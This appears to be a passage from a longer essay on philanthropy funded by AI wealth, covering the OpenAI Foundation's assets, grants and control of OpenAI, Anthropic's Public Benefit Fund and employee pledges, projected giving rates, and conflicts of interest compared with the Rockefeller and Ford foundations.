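OpenAI's foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The foundation has more than any other American charity, including Harvard and the Gates Foundation. Almost none of it is cash, so the foundation has to sell shares or borrow against them to spend large amounts.

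Its giving has been much smaller. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, though it had held the new shares for only two months of that year. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. It seems to be on track to do so. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Approvals at that rate come to $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of its assets at the end of 2025.

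The foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience. After inflation, this is roughly a hundred times what Ford and Rockefeller gave the rice institute in its first twelve years. But the foundation gave no time frame, as the broadcaster WDBO noted, and at $1.5 billion a year it would take about 17 years to give the full amount.

The health programme will pay for research on Alzheimer's disease, other deadly diseases that get too little funding, and open medical data. The AI resilience programme covers AI's effects on children, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models, including independent testing and stronger industry standards. A third programme helps charities and communities use AI. In March Taylor also listed work on jobs and the economy, but none of the three priority programmes now on the OpenAI Foundation's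 website is specifically about jobs.

The foundation also controls the company, a power that no donor in the earlier cases had. It kept that control after the restructuring, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) explains, and it appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who reviewed the restructuring, secured a safety committee at the foundation that can stop the company from releasing a model. McCormick could stop paying Pincus but had no control over what Searle sold. The OpenAI Foundation could in principle pay for a better design and make OpenAI its large adopter.

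It is less clear that the foundation could use this power against the company's wishes. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The staff had a financial reason to want him back, since a sale of their shares was pending.

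The foundation and the company also share people. Taylor chairs both boards, and when the restructuring took effect nearly all the foundation's directors were also directors of the company. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience programme, which is responsible for independent model testing. The head of the programme for charities was an OpenAI vice-president. But the head of the health programme came from Coefficient Giving, and in September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board. Christiano is a safety researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, so he should be harder to reassure than most directors.

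### Anthropic's fund and its employees

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. The fund gets 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approve, and the board can add another 2 percent for every 50 percent that the company's value rises above a set baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, said the first 5 percent could be worth around $70 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the figure at $100 billion if the company's value reached $2 trillion.

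The extra shares would make the fund grow faster than the company. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the fund's 5 percent is worth $50 billion. If the company's value grows by half, to $1.5 trillion, and the board adds the 2 percent, the fund would have 7 percent of the shares, worth $105 billion, more than double its original value.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. It can make grants, invest, or give money directly to groups of people. Unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum each year or publish its grants. Anthropic says it will not use any of the shares in the fund for lobbying or political giving. This stops the company from buying political influence with money set aside for the public, but it also stops the fund from paying for a campaign for stricter rules on AI.

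Anthropic doesn't plan to use the fund to change how it builds AI. Research on safety and interpretability will stay inside the company, because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund's suggested uses include large donations to charities and direct payments to people, with workers who lose out because of AI as the main example. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem. Money for displaced workers could do a great deal of good, but it wouldn't change the technology. Acemoglu proposed instead to build AI that displaces fewer workers.

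Anthropic's founders and employees may have more to give than the fund. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth and that about half the employees take part in a program in which the company matches the shares they pledge. The company matched early employees' pledges three to one, Olson says, so someone who pledged $1 million in shares directed $4 million to charity.

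Anthropic says roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good, counting the fund. The 15 percent outside the fund would be worth about $210 billion on AFP's valuation, three times the value of the fund. These donors can disagree with one another and with the company, and after selling their shares they no longer depend on its success. Many may still have similar priorities. Olson reports that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good.

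### How much of the money will move?

Most of the argument about scale began with *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy*, a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff, who runs the climate programme at the payments company Stripe. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) summarises her estimates of new giving from AI wealth as ranging from nearly $40 billion to $100 billion. She wrote that $50 billion a year would fund about six Gates Foundations, or 333 of the Arc Institute, a nonprofit biology laboratory.

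Geneva Global, which advises donors, expects much less. It quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says the very rich usually give about 1.2 percent of their assets a year. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of almost no major billionaires, other than MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent 10 percent or more.

The table applies these rates to the OpenAI Foundation's assets and to the 20 percent of Anthropic that the company says will go to the public good. The middle row uses the 5 percent that US law requires private foundations to pay out. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not legally a private foundation.

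| Share given each year | OpenAI Foundation ($167 billion) | Anthropic pledges ($280 billion) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $2.0 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 5% | $8.4 billion | $14.0 billion | $22.4 billion |
| 10% | $16.7 billion | $28.0 billion | $44.7 billion |

To reach $50 billion a year, these donors would have to give about 11 percent of their assets annually, more than almost any billionaire has sustained. The table leaves out OpenAI's employees and both companies' investors, and share prices may keep rising. But the OpenAI Foundation's rate so far, 0.9 percent, is closer to Allardice's figure than to Ransohoff's forecast. That rate will probably rise, because a new foundation needs time to hire staff. Even the amount in the table's top row is more than five times what Coefficient Giving spends in a year.

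Some charities may be spending donations from AI wealth before they receive them. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what if the third wave is a puddle*, describes organisations competing for the new donors' attention and changing their strategies to absorb sums that may never come. It calls this the closest thing to a bubble that the philanthropic market has produced. The donors' wealth depends on AI companies' share prices, so a crash would reduce their giving just after the charities had expanded to receive it.

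John McIntire, a more suspicious critic, treats the talk of future generosity in *always be closing* as part of a public relations campaign by the AI industry. If he is right, the promises may already be helping the companies by making officials and voters friendlier before the donors have paid out much. The promises could still be sincere, and Anthropic's employees presumably had no such campaign in mind when they pledged their shares.

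### Several Weavers at once

Gilliam wrote his advice to copy Warren Weaver with the OpenAI Foundation in mind. He said in FreakTakes that if he ran the foundation, he would hang Weaver's photograph in the lobby and give the people he chose more freedom than a company gives its executives.

Weaver's division spent roughly $2 million a year in the 1930s, a little under $50 million in today's money. The OpenAI Foundation could pay for about thirty such divisions at its current rate of $1.5 billion a year. Each would provide a much smaller share of its field's funding than Weaver's did, because governments and companies now spend so much more on science, but a few could still dominate a very young field.

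Gilliam suggests creating new fields, building scientific instruments, and making discoveries that take more hands-on work than thinking. He worries that we may end up with superhuman intelligence that is "wildly under-sensed", because universities and investors underfund tools for measuring living things. Outside biology, he mentions test fields for construction methods, like the plots where breeders try out crops.

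Geneva Global doubts that charities need more new ventures. It thinks they already run too many pilot projects and would rather donors expanded proven programmes. This is sensible advice for a donor who wants to reduce poverty, but a donor who wants to steer a technology usually has to pay for something unproven, because firms are more likely to fund the proven version themselves. Geneva Global is more convincing when it says that Silicon Valley has produced about as many bad donors as good ones.

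Almost everything on Gilliam's list uses AI to improve some other technology, which avoids most of the conflict of interest. A foundation that owns OpenAI shares can pay for better microscopes or Alzheimer's drugs without threatening OpenAI, much as a foundation funded by oil wealth could pay for better wheat. Gilliam may therefore be right that AI money can create new fields, even if the same donors are badly placed to change AI.

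### Giving against one's own shares

The conflict is clearest in the foundation's programme on model safety. Suppose it gives $10 million to an independent laboratory, which finds a serious flaw in OpenAI's newest model. If the news lowers OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the foundation's equity falls by $1.4 billion, which is 140 times the grant and more than all the grants it approved in eight months. The loss would be larger if a donor-funded campaign led to rules that made AI agents less profitable.

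The foundation's OpenAI shares could bias its grantmaking even if nobody there is greedy. The shares are also meant to pay for medical research, so people who care only about Alzheimer's disease have a reason to hope that OpenAI does well. Staff who came from OpenAI may own shares themselves, and they are likely to believe in what they helped build. A grantmaker might never set out to reject projects critical of OpenAI, but still find friendlier ones more promising.

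The financial part of this argument has a good answer. If OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, a foundation that spends 1 percent of its assets a year would still have more than it could spend for decades. The foundation's formal purpose is to make sure advanced AI benefits everyone, not to preserve its endowment, so it could lose $14 billion on a safer design and consider the money well spent. It can bear such a loss better than OpenAI's other shareholders, who have no such purpose.

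Competitors are a harder problem. If the foundation ordered OpenAI to sell only cautious, non-agentic systems, customers who wanted agents could buy them from Anthropic or Google. The foundation would have changed one company's products but lost much of its influence over the industry. It would have to choose changes that other companies would copy or that a regulator would require from all of them. An outside donor who funded the same design would not have this problem, because it would have no market share to lose.

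### What the grants show so far

In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists legal aid offices, arts groups and local newspapers among the recipients. JustFix is exploring tools that help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable.

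The grants are unrestricted, and the nonprofits may use any company's AI or none. This is evidence of independence, since a foundation that wanted to sell ChatGPT would have attached conditions. But the grants are still meant to explore what AI can do for charities, which Lucy Bernholz thinks is the wrong priority for foundations. Most of the foundation's other announcements in September, such as AI forecasts for small farmers and a project on voice technology, were also about spreading AI's benefits. These projects may help many people, and some would count as augmentation tools, but they are unlikely to change what OpenAI builds.

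Taylor's plan for independent testing could do more. Its effect would depend largely on whether the testers could choose what to examine and publish their results without asking OpenAI, and whether a critical report would endanger their next grant. A long grant that the foundation could not withdraw would help, as the Howard Hughes institute's long appointments helped its biologists take risks. A second funder with no stake in OpenAI would also help.

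Individual donors provide the best evidence that people who own shares in AI companies will fund a rival design. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part, according to the company's announcement. In 2025, Tallinn and the organisations that Moskovitz and Schmidt fund were among the first donors to LawZero, which argues that companies such as Anthropic are building the wrong kind of system.

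This is encouraging, but the donors had little to lose. The three men had become rich through Skype, Facebook and Google, so they did not need Anthropic to succeed. LawZero had raised only about $30 million from all its donors at that point, and a guardrail for other companies' agents might even help Anthropic sell more agents. The evidence would be stronger if donors whose whole fortune was in one AI company funded work likely to reduce its profits.

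### Did Rockefeller money ever work against oil?

Early industrialists such as Carnegie and Rockefeller kept what Collab Fund's *The Best Charity of the Next 50 Years Might Be a Company* calls two ledgers, one for business and one for giving. None of the Rockefeller programmes in the earlier cases conflicted with the oil business. Molecular biology had little to do with oil, and the new crops probably helped the business slightly, since factories make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas and many farmers pump water with diesel engines. Nothing suggests that the foundation chose to work on crops for this reason, but it also never had to choose between its programmes and its wealth.

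The Rockefeller Foundation faced an early conflict of interest over the family's coal business. In April 1914 militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, and about twenty people died, many of them children. The Rockefellers controlled the mining company. Later that year their foundation hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to study industrial relations. He designed a system of worker representation for the family's company that kept the independent union out. A federal commission criticized the arrangement, and for years afterwards the foundation mostly avoided research on controversial economic questions.

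Rockefeller charities eventually worked against oil, but only about a century after the Rockefeller Foundation began, and AI donors who want to influence the technology can't wait that long. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a separate charity set up by the founder's descendants, helped pay for journalism on what Exxon had known about climate change, and in 2016 it announced it would sell its fossil fuel investments. The Rockefeller Foundation made a similar promise in 2020. By then oil was a small part of its endowment, and the people running the foundation had not built the oil business.

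They could sell their shares instead. The Ford Foundation sold its Ford Motor Company shares between 1956 and 1974 and reinvested the money elsewhere. It gave up no control, because its shares carried no votes. The System Development Foundation sold its stake in one deal and lost its say in the company it had created.

The OpenAI Foundation might be able to avoid that choice. It owns only 26 percent of the company but can appoint the whole board because it has special governance rights. If those rights survived a sale, the foundation could gradually sell most of its ordinary shares, spend the proceeds, and still appoint the directors. It would then have much less to lose from a decision that reduced OpenAI's profits. Other investors would probably object to being governed by an owner that no longer shared their losses, and selling too quickly would lower the price of the foundation's remaining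 shares.
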